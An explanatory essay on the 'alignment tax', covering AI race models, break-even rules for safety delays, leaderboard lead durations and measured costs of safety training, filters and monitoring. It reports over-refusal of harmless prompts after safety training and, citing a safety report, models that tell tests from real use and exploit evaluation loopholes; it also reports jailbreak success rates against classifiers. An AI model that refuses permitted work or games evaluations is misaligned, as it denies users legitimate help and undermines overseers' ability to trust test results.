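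A developer can convert a performance penalty into a running cost by using more computing power to recover what it lost. If an aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one, it needs twice as much computation, a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40 percent, but a reader of *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* noticed that this counts the answer the model would have written anyway.)

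A developer can also shorten a delay by offering a less useful product for a while. OpenAI planned to release Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to a group of testers, and with safeguards that would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse, but they also meant that ordinary customers didn't have to wait until the company was ready to offer everyone the whole model.

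Whether money or time matters more depends on what the AI system is for. Leike considers systems that do alignment research inside a company. If this research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to only 11 percent, which a company might well accept. But few customers would pay eleven times the usual price for a product. Delay still matters for research systems, because alignment research has to keep up with the models it is meant to make safe.

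### A race in which money and speed are separate

*To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, models an AI race and treats the money spent on precautions separately from the speed lost to them. Two firms compete over a series of rounds, and each can be safe or unsafe.

- *W* is the number of rounds a safe firm needs to finish the race.
- *s* is the speed of an unsafe firm, when a safe firm's speed is 1. An unsafe firm finishes in *W*/*s* rounds.
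- *c* is what a safe firm pays for its precautions in each round.
- *b* is the revenue available in each round, which the firms share in proportion to their speed.
- *B* is the prize for finishing first. Firms that finish together share it.
- *p*<sub>r</sub> is the probability that a firm that never takes precautions suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.
- *p*<sub>fo</sub> is the probability that others find out in a given round that a firm is unsafe, which costs it that round's revenue.

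The firms tend to copy the strategies of firms that earn more than they do, rather than calculating their best strategy. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Roughly, safe behaviour spreads if a safe firm earns more on average than an unsafe one when each is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival.

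In a short race, the prize is so large compared with the revenue along the way that *b* and *c* hardly matter. Two safe firms each earn *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe firms earn *s* times as much per round because they finish sooner, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>. Both firms are therefore better off being safe when *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) is less than 1, which means that

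*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this to spread. Measured in units of *B*/*W*, a safe firm earns ½ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which always beats it. An unsafe firm earns *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) against a safe rival and half of that against another unsafe firm. The safe firm does better on average when ½ is more than 1½ × *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), or

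*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, safety is best for both firms once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent, but it spreads only above 78 percent. Between those thresholds, unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves all firms worse off. In the paper's simulations of a 100-round race, unsafe firms took over at a risk of 60 percent and safe ones at 90 percent. With five competitors, safety is still best for everyone above 33 percent but spreads only above 94 percent, because one unsafe firm is enough to beat all the safe ones.

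The cost of precautions, *c*, appears in neither formula. A safety measure that costs only money does not affect the outcome of a short race, while one that takes time can decide it.

In a long race, the prize is so far away that firms live on the revenue from each round. Being safe is now best for both firms when

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b*(1 − *p*<sub>fo</sub>²)).

This formula no longer includes speed, but it now includes money. The table uses the paper's formulas to show what happens when precautions become cheaper or quicker. The first row uses the paper's standard values for cost and speed, with a revenue of 4 per round and no chance that anyone discovers unsafe behaviour.

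| Cost and speed | Short race: risk above which safety is best for both | Short race: risk above which always-safe firms spread | Long race: risk above which safety is best for both | Long race: risk above which always-safe firms spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 50% | 64% |
| Half the money cost (*c* = 0.5) | 33% | 78% | 25% | 41% |
| Half the speed gain (*s* = 1.25) | 20% | 73% | 50% | 58% |

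Halving the money cost changes nothing in the short race but makes safety much more attractive in the long one. Halving the speed gain helps in the short race, and it also helps safe firms spread a little in the long race, because a faster firm takes a larger share of each round's revenue. A company that expects the decisive breakthrough within two years and a company that expects to sell AI products for decades could therefore disagree about whether the same safety measure is worth adopting.

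The short-race result exaggerates the importance of small delays because it assumes that the faster firm wins the entire prize. A company that releases its model a few days late doesn't normally lose the whole market. Under this assumption, though, safe behaviour would spread only above a risk of 67 percent, even if skipping precautions made a firm just 1 percent faster.

Long races can also make firms more cautious than is good for them. If others discover unsafe behaviour half the time, always-safe firms spread even when there is no risk of disaster. Yet all the firms would earn more by skipping precautions at any risk below 33 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in a long race. But their measure of social welfare is the firms' average payoff, so it leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

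The model also assumes that every firm is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race in networks where a few firms have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe behaviour became rarer under almost all conditions, in both short and long races, but it hardly changed in a grid where all firms had the same number of competitors. A government might therefore reduce unsafe behaviour a lot by influencing only the few firms with many competitors.

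### Releasing too early or waiting for somebody else

A delay also gives a developer time to learn whether its product is safe, from its own tests or from what happens to a rival. Choi and colleagues model both ways of learning with two firms that have each developed an AI product and can release it now or one period later. A firm that waits can test its product in private. A firm that releases now finds out for certain whether its product is safe, but must pay for part of the harm before withdrawing it if it is unsafe. If the product is safe and the other firm releases later, the first firm keeps more than half of the customers.

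Suppose the market is worth 100 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that the products are unsafe, and they are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Releasing an unsafe product costs 450 in liability, which the firms share if they release together. The table gives one firm's average profit over the two periods, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Chance that tests detect an unsafe product | First firm's later market share | Both wait | Firm releases alone | Firm waits while rival releases | Both release |
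|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 40 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| 100% | 60% | 40 | 38 | 32 | 35 |
| 100% | 70% | 40 | 46 | 24 | 35 |
| 50% | 55% | 6 | 34 | 36 | 35 |

With perfect tests, the firms do best if both wait. If being first secures 70 percent of the later market, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each releases early whatever the other does and both end up with 35 instead of 40. At 60 percent it becomes a stag hunt, where each firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. The economists call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". At 55 percent, being first is worth so little that both firms wait.

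The incentive is different in the last row, where the firms' own tests miss half of all unsafe products, so a rival's release is a much better source of information. One firm releases and the other prefers to wait and see what happens, because waiting yields 36 and releasing yields 35.

Sometimes neither firm wants to release first. Suppose the chance that the products are unsafe rises to 24 percent, tests detect 80 percent of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps 55 percent of the market. Each firm would earn 22 if both released and 19 if both waited. But a firm earns 34 by waiting while its rival releases, and 10 by releasing alone. Competition therefore leads both to wait, although each would earn more if they coordinated and both released.

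Choi and colleagues judge this delay by its effect on the firms' joint profit and find it excessive. If a disaster would harm the public far more than it costs the firms, the public will usually be better off when both wait. The economists suggest holding firms liable for more of the harm they cause and reducing the advantage of being first, with direct regulation where these measures aren't enough. Their model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. Waiting to learn from a rival's mistake doesn't protect against harm if the mistake can't be reversed.

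## How large must the cost of safety be to rule it out?

A long delay can be worthwhile if it makes a disaster much less likely. Whether a developer should accept one depends on how much the delay lowers its chance of winning and how much it raises its chance of avoiding a disaster.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a developer wins the race with probability *w* if it skips a safety measure, and with a lower probability *w*′ if it takes the time to adopt the measure. Its winning system causes a disaster with probability *p* without the measure and *p*′ with it. To keep the first calculation simple, let losing be as bad for the developer as a disaster, so that both are worth nothing. The developer then gains only if it wins and no disaster follows. The probability of that is *w*(1 − *p*) without the measure and *w*′(1 − *p*′) with it, so the measure is worth adopting when

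(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*) > *w*/*w*′.

In words, the developer's chance of avoiding disaster has to grow by a larger factor than its chance of winning shrinks.

To apply the rule, we need to know how much a delay reduces the chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, assumes that each month of delay multiplies a developer's odds of winning (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) by *e*<sup>−0.075</sup>, or about 0.93. If two rivals are evenly matched, a one-month delay therefore lowers the delayed developer's chance of winning from 50 percent to 48. Gan chose the monthly rate to make a model of the race fit a scenario, and nobody has measured it.

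With this rate, the longest delay the developer should accept, in months, is

ln(2(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*) − 1)/0.075.

If the measure cuts the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent, the chance of avoiding disaster grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The chance of winning can therefore fall from 50 percent to 42 percent before the measure stops being worthwhile, which corresponds to a delay of about 4.2 months. If the measure cuts the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent, the chance of winning can fall only to 49.5 percent, which corresponds to a delay of about 8 days.

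These risks are the developer's own estimates, so a developer that is less worried has less reason to wait. Suppose developers agree that a measure removes three-quarters of the danger. One that puts the danger at 20 percent should accept a delay of up to 4.2 months for it, but one that puts the danger at 4 percent should accept only 25 days. A developer that puts the danger below about 3.7 percent should refuse even a one-month delay for a measure that removes all of it.

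The acceptable delay also depends on the race. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time. In the row where losing is less bad, the rival's system is assumed to carry the original risk.

| Situation | Longest acceptable delay if risk falls from 20% to 5% | If risk falls from 5% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Two level rivals, losing worth nothing | 4.2 months | 8 days |
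| Three level rivals | 3.3 months | 6 days |
| A rival's safe success is worth half the developer's own | 7.5 months | 17 days |
| Each month of delay cuts the odds by 14% instead of 7% | 2.1 months | 4 days |
| The developer starts six months ahead | 5.2 months | 11 days |
| Each month cuts the odds by 63%, rivals level | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Each month cuts the odds by 63%, developer six months ahead | 4.3 months | 50 days |

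If a rival's success is worth half as much to the developer as its own, the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense is 0.5, and each percentage point of risk removed counts double in the break-even rule. It would also count double if losing were still worth nothing but a disaster were as far below losing as winning is above it. The weight on risk depends on how much worse a disaster is than losing, which is partly a judgement about the rival.

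A sharper contest, where a small delay matters more to who wins, is very bad for evenly matched rivals but not necessarily for a leader. If each month of delay cuts a developer's odds of winning by 63 percent, one that is six months ahead is almost certain to win, and remains so until it has used up a good part of its lead. It can accept 50 days of delay for the smaller cut in risk, compared with 11 days in the milder contest. This is similar to *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can use its lead for safety.

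How much a developer should pay for a safety measure depends on how much winning is worth. If a developer has an even chance of winning, cutting the risk from 5 to 4 percent raises its chance of winning safely by half a percentage point. If winning is worth $100 billion, that half point is worth $500 million, so the developer should pay $120 million for the measure as long as it causes no delay. If winning is worth $10 billion, the half point is worth only $50 million, and the developer should refuse. A developer might therefore pay more than $100 million for one safety measure but reject a cheaper one that takes ten days.

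No single size of alignment tax rules out safety for every developer. A developer that is worried about risk and has a comfortable lead might readily accept a three-month delay, while one that is less worried and in a close race might refuse it. The argument for coordination is strongest when rivals are close, each thinks its own safety work would remove little risk, and winning is worth far more than coming second.

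### The hurdle for one more month

The simplest version of the break-even rule assumes that losing the race is worth nothing to a developer. It therefore ignores the danger from the rival's system, which could not make the loser any worse off. Gan's model adds a *shared hazard*, the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the value of every company, whoever causes it. Without a catastrophe, every company keeps some value and the winner also gets a prize.

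The race takes place during a *takeoff period*, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, chooses what share to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest.

Slowing down has two opposite effects on the danger. Safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but the company also spends longer running systems that could cause a catastrophe. *V*, the value of a month, is the net fall in hazard from one more month of delay. When companies race at the speed Gan assumes, the extra knowledge removes about 10.8 points of hazard a month and the extra exposure adds about 2.6, so *V* is roughly 8.3 percent. (Hazard here is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For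 small values it is nearly the same as a probability, and a total of *H* means a probability of 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.)

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

- *N* is the number of companies, which is 3.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later. It is 0.25 percent.
- *κ* is the contest sensitivity, which is 0.075. Each month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by *e*<sup>*κ*</sup>.
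- *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, which is 0.5. (It has nothing to do with circles.) With three companies, this means that the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser.

The formula follows from what one company loses by waiting alone. It loses 0.25 percent because its reward comes a month later. It loses another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls from 33.3 percent to 31.7 percent, and the prize makes up half of what it expects to get. The total loss is 2.75 percent. But the company's own research produces only a third of the industry's hazard. To lower the danger it faces by 2.75 points, it has to cut the hazard from its own research by three times as much in relative terms, which gives the hurdle of 8.3 percent.

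Under a common rule, no company loses ground by waiting, and each benefits from the reduction in everybody's hazard. The only remaining drawback is that the reward comes later, so a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces hazard by more than *r*, or 0.25 percent. A month that reduces hazard by 1 percent is therefore well worth it for the three companies together, but far from worthwhile for any of them alone.

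The next table shows the consequences of each hurdle, including two hypothetical cases in which only one reason for racing remains. The 37-month figure was calculated with the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| What the companies do | Hurdle for a month of delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
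| Race, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, yet it makes the takeoff period less than four times as long. Each company's computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a large amount. Research speed also rises only with the square root of the computing power used for it. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the period by only four months.

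The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, partly by ending the contest for the prize and partly by making companies count the harm to their rivals. The share due to each depends on which change comes first. Ending the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement. If companies first have to count the harm to their rivals, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and ending the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for 65 percent.

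The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of its hazard triples the weight it gives, relative to that hazard, to every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Either change alone would slow the race drastically, so the shared hazard matters a good deal despite the 91 percent figure.

Gan also considers a case in which every company immediately publishes all its capability research. No company could get ahead, and each company's discoveries would speed up all the others, so the hurdle would fall to the same 0.25 percent as under a common rule. Real companies publish late or keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

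### What one company's restraint achieves

Suppose one of the three companies adopts a low research share while the other two remain free to choose.

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopted that share | Part of the common rule's improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
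| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first case, the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 points. If the rivals had carried on at 50 percent, it would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because the restrained company would no longer be adding much hazard. So about 14 of the 18 points come from that company's slower research, and the other 4 or so from its rivals following its example.

If one company slows only slightly, its rivals might not follow. In a race between three companies, the rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. With Gan's standard values, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

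By the model's formulas, the restrained company's chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe. If all three companies adopted the same research share, each would expect more than three times what it gets from racing, a much larger gap than in the two-developer prisoner's dilemma.

### How far to trust the numbers

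Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 percent from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI. The group proposed that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. Its example had three companies and assessors who expected an 18-month takeoff, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed and around 40 percent under the cap. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

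The model also depends on the 40 percent figure. Gan treats it as the effect of a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period, and uses it to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger. In the scenario, however, the 40 percent comes from a system of risk limits, a different policy.

AI Futures Project also assumed that US companies would have to stay ahead of China, which it thought would catch up in about a year if they stopped. The common rule in Gan's main calculation has no such deadline and adds more than four years. If the rule may add at most 12 months, the companies' best option is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe, which is much lower than 75 percent but still far above 6 percent.

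The contest sensitivity, *κ*, depends on these assumptions too. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and chose *κ* to produce that result. The 8.3 percent hurdle therefore comes mostly from how fast the companies are assumed to race. That speed determines only the product of *κ* and *π*, so if the prize made up a quarter of what is at stake instead of half, *κ* would have to be 0.15, and the 4.2 months in the first break-even case would become 2.1.

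A lower level of danger changes the result even more. In a second version of the model, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. A month of delay then removes only 1.7 percent of hazard, so a much weaker contest can explain the same speed. *κ* falls to about 0.01, and at that value our level developer could accept more than two and a half years of delay to cut its risk from 20 to 5 percent. A common rule still lowers the probability of catastrophe in this version, from 25 percent to 3.8 percent. Ending the contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if it comes first and 20 percent if it comes second.

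For some inputs, no value of *κ* fits. This happens when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because each month at a given level of capability becomes so dangerous that moving through it quickly avoids a lot of exposure. It also happens when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Companies would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even if speed did not improve their chance of winning the prize, because they would want their reward sooner and would count only a third of the hazard. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers were not asked to assume a race at full speed.

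Because the safety share is fixed, the companies can respond to danger only by slowing down, not by doing more safety research. The hurdle is therefore what a company will accept in exchange for delay alone, and a measure that makes a system safer in some other way could be worth much more per month. The companies also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't race early and slow down near the end, when most of the danger comes. Their payoffs omit the revenue they earn along the way and any harm to the public.

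The comparison between the two hurdles still holds as long as there are at least two companies and arriving early improves a company's chance of the prize. Under those conditions, a company that chooses alone will demand more safety for a month of delay than the companies would demand together. The model is much less informative about the size of the difference.

### How long a lead lasts

In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long each leading model had stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until the end of June 2026 the lead changed 17 times. The median leader in that period stayed on top for about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1,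 stayed there for 98 days.

This count understates how long some companies stay ahead, because it tracks models rather than companies. It implies that a developer with the best model has less than two months to spare, but OpenAI's o1 took the top place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so the company led for more than six months in a row. It led for almost six more months in 2025, when o3, o3-pro and GPT-5 held the top place in turn, according to Epoch AI's figures. Some of the changes are also too small to be statistically significant, and leaving them out would lengthen several of the leads.

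How long a model stays at the top also differs from how far it leads its nearest rival. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so we can convert a gap in scores into months. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored 161.3, and the best rival model in Epoch's table, Claude Opus 4.7, had 156.3. At that rate, the lead was about four months. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0 and cut the lead to about a week.

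Companies release models in jumps, and Anthropic was presumably far along in developing Fable 5 when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, so it didn't necessarily do four months of research in seven weeks. A developer deciding whether it can accept a delay needs to know what its rivals have in training, which public scores don't show.

Frontier companies also face competition from the developers behind them. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A developer that held back a leading model for 4.2 months, as the first break-even case allows, might find that customers could already download one about as good.

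### Is losing the top score the same as losing the race?

The lead in AI clearly hasn't been permanent so far. OpenAI lost the top place to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took it back in April. There is often no single leader, either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores from November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 won on a coding benchmark, by 69.9 percent to 61.2, but trailed on a test of business workflows, by 51.4 percent to 53.9.

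The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the best model's edge over the others has shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. A small edge might instead show that the contest is very close. But if customers hardly notice the difference between first and second place, a developer loses little by dropping to second for a few weeks. Frequent changes at the top would then suggest that companies can wait, because they could easily regain the lead.

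This reasoning fits a race for customers, but it fits a race to automate AI research less well, because a developer with better AI could use it to build the next model faster. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate concerned a model that Anthropic had not released. If it is right, the lead that matters most may not show up in public scores.

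What a safety measure delays would also matter a great deal. A developer that postpones a release but keeps using the model internally may lose the top score without slowing its own research. If it can't use the model internally either, and the model would have nearly doubled the speed of its research, it loses almost a month of extra progress for each month it waits, which is much harder to recover than a place on a leaderboard.

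Suppose a developer really is seven weeks ahead of its only rival. If each month of delay cuts its odds of winning by 7 percent, it can accept about four and a half months of delay to lower its risk of disaster from 20 to 5 percent, even though that would put it well behind. If each month cuts its odds by 63 percent, it can accept only about three weeks for the same reduction, and about two days to lower the risk from 5 percent to 4.

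## What do safety measures cost developers now?

Most of the costs that researchers and developers have measured so far are losses of performance, extra computation, and staff and chips that a company could have used to build its next model, rather than delays that use up its lead over competitors.

### Lost performance

Training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, provided early evidence of a performance penalty. OpenAI reported losses on some benchmarks, while Anthropic found in 2021 that larger models lost little. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues were the first to study these losses thoroughly. They found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Combining the parameters of different models was the best remedy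 they tried, but a slight loss remained.

Since 2025, much of this research has concerned *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful questions. Each training run used 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. The examples in DirectRefusal have a short, fixed piece of reasoning before the refusal, while those in SafeChain have long reasoning before the answer.

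The original model averaged 63.4 percent on three tests of maths and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of harmful questions. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but accuracy fell to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent the model scored before it learned to reason. SafeChain reduced accuracy only to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8 percent of the time. The accuracy averages are rough because one of the three tests is a maths competition with only 30 problems. Three of those problems account for almost half of the loss of accuracy from SafeChain.

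A larger drop in capability didn't always come with more safety. Training on SafeChain lowered another model, LIMO32B, by 8 points on a test of graduate-level science, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the same test, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which therefore resembled its own reasoning.

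*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by having a model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. The model was s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the one in the first study. Ordinary training on the safety dataset DirectRefusal lowered its average on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. With the rewritten examples, the average fell only to 48.7 percent, and the model responded safely to 96.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 99.5 percent after ordinary training and 38.3 percent before any safety training. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, another safety dataset, where it raised the final reasoning average from 40.7 to 44.1 percent.

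In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claimed to have eliminated the penalty. They train a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculate the change to the model's parameters that would most improve safety, *g*<sub>s</sub>, and the change that would most improve reasoning, *g*<sub>r</sub>. If the two conflict, meaning that their product *g*<sub>s</sub>·*g*<sub>r</sub> is negative, they replace the safety change with

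*g*<sub>s</sub> − (*g*<sub>s</sub>·*g*<sub>r</sub> / |*g*<sub>r</sub>|²) *g*<sub>r</sub>.

This subtracts the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. Suppose a model has two parameters, reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0), and safety improves in the direction (−3, 4). The dot product is −3, so the corrected safety change is (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). If the step is very small, the model still becomes safer, though by less than it would have, and its reasoning doesn't suffer. Reasoning may suffer with larger steps, but the proof limits how much.

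With this method, the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8 percent. The average for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent, including a 6-point drop on one of the coding tests, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93 percent.

Much of the downside of safety training seems to have shifted to wrongful refusals. Before safety training, the smaller model refused 4.7 percent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and afterwards it refused 47.7 percent. Extra training on harmless prompts lowered this to 22.3 percent. But the reasoning average of 64.8 percent appears to come from the version without the extra training, because the safety scores reported with it match that version's. So it is unclear whether any one model both kept its reasoning ability and refused only 22.3 percent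 of these prompts. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than these rates suggest, because few of their questions look dangerous.

Training on the same safety examples can reduce performance by very different amounts. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's average reasoning score by 17 points, but Sun and colleagues, using different tests, found a loss of only 4 points in a DeepSeek model of similar size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues that the loss depends on how researchers train and test a model, and that they should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. This is more convincing than the 2025 survey's definition of the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance.

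Nearly all of these experiments add safety training to a finished open model, and in the first two studies the training is crude. DirectRefusal took Huang and colleagues only ten minutes on eight chips. A company that builds its own model can start earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data to encourage aligned behaviour, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

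### Filters and monitoring

Anthropic uses filters to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in January 2025, increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The filters reduced the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent.

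A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the extra computation at roughly 1 percent. The saving comes mostly from a *probe*, a simple formula that checks for signs of danger in numbers Claude already calculates. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter model with 4 billion parameters. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent only about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger filter for a second check.

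The later *Constitutional Classifiers* paper also reports a 40-fold reduction in computation, but relative to an intermediate design that used 50 percent more than the original. The new system needs 3.5 percent as much computation as the original. That would be 0.8 percent of the computation used to run the model, which fits the company's estimate of roughly 1 percent.

The improvement in refusals needs a similar correction. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But when its researchers compared the old and new designs side by side, the old one refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic, so most of the drop probably came from adjustments they had made to the old filters before that comparison.

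The cheaper system was also harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original design. But the filters inspect conversations and cover only one group of dangers, while OpenAI's monitoring, which adds about 20 percent overhead, is meant for the company's riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. The monitoring therefore doesn't help rivals without it undercut OpenAI's prices, but OpenAI has to pay for the computing power itself.

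### Computing power and staff for safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12 percent for safety monitoring. EconoTimes attributes the 12 percent to AI-driven research and development, so the two accounts share only the 6 percent figure for safety.

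Anthropic's 6 percent is near the bottom of Leike's range for InstructGPT, though he compared alignment with the whole cost of developing GPT-3. Anthropic's figure leaves out the computing power that serves customers. If research and development took 60 percent of the company's computing power, safety work would have taken 3.6 percent of the total. The estimate is Anthropic's own and covers a single week, which may not be typical.

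Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards by the end of November 2026, and was moving more than 100 others. Even at a million dollars a year each, 100 people would cost $100 million a year, which Anthropic can afford. But the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and they may be hard to replace quickly. A fixed cost can therefore slow a developer down even when it has plenty of money.

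Not all of this work is part of the alignment tax. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that cared nothing about alignment would still want to fix many of them, because competitors could use them to steal its technology.

### Time

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the new model would make researchers 20 percent faster, they lose about three days' worth of work at their old speed. Anthropic gives up more by postponing its next training run by at least six weeks, since the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports.

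The delay that ordinary testing adds to a release is harder to measure, because some tests run while the company is waiting for other things. An outsider would have to know when the company would have released the model without the tests.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. Two weeks of the same tests may therefore provide less assurance than they did a year earlier, so a short testing period doesn't show that adequate testing takes little time.

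### The costs side by side

The table leaves out ordinary testing, because its length doesn't reveal how much it delays a release.

| Form of cost | Measure and date | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance penalty | Safety training of s1.1-32B, March 2025 | Same model before safety training, three reasoning tests | Loss of 7 to 31 points | Huang and colleagues |
| Performance penalty | Training of s1.1-7B on examples it rewrote, February 2026 | Same model before safety training, four reasoning tests | Loss of 9 to 16 points | Xie and colleagues |
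| Performance penalty | SAVeR² on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, November 2026 | Same models before safety training, five general tests | Between a loss of 0.7 points and a gain of 1.5 | Sun and colleagues |
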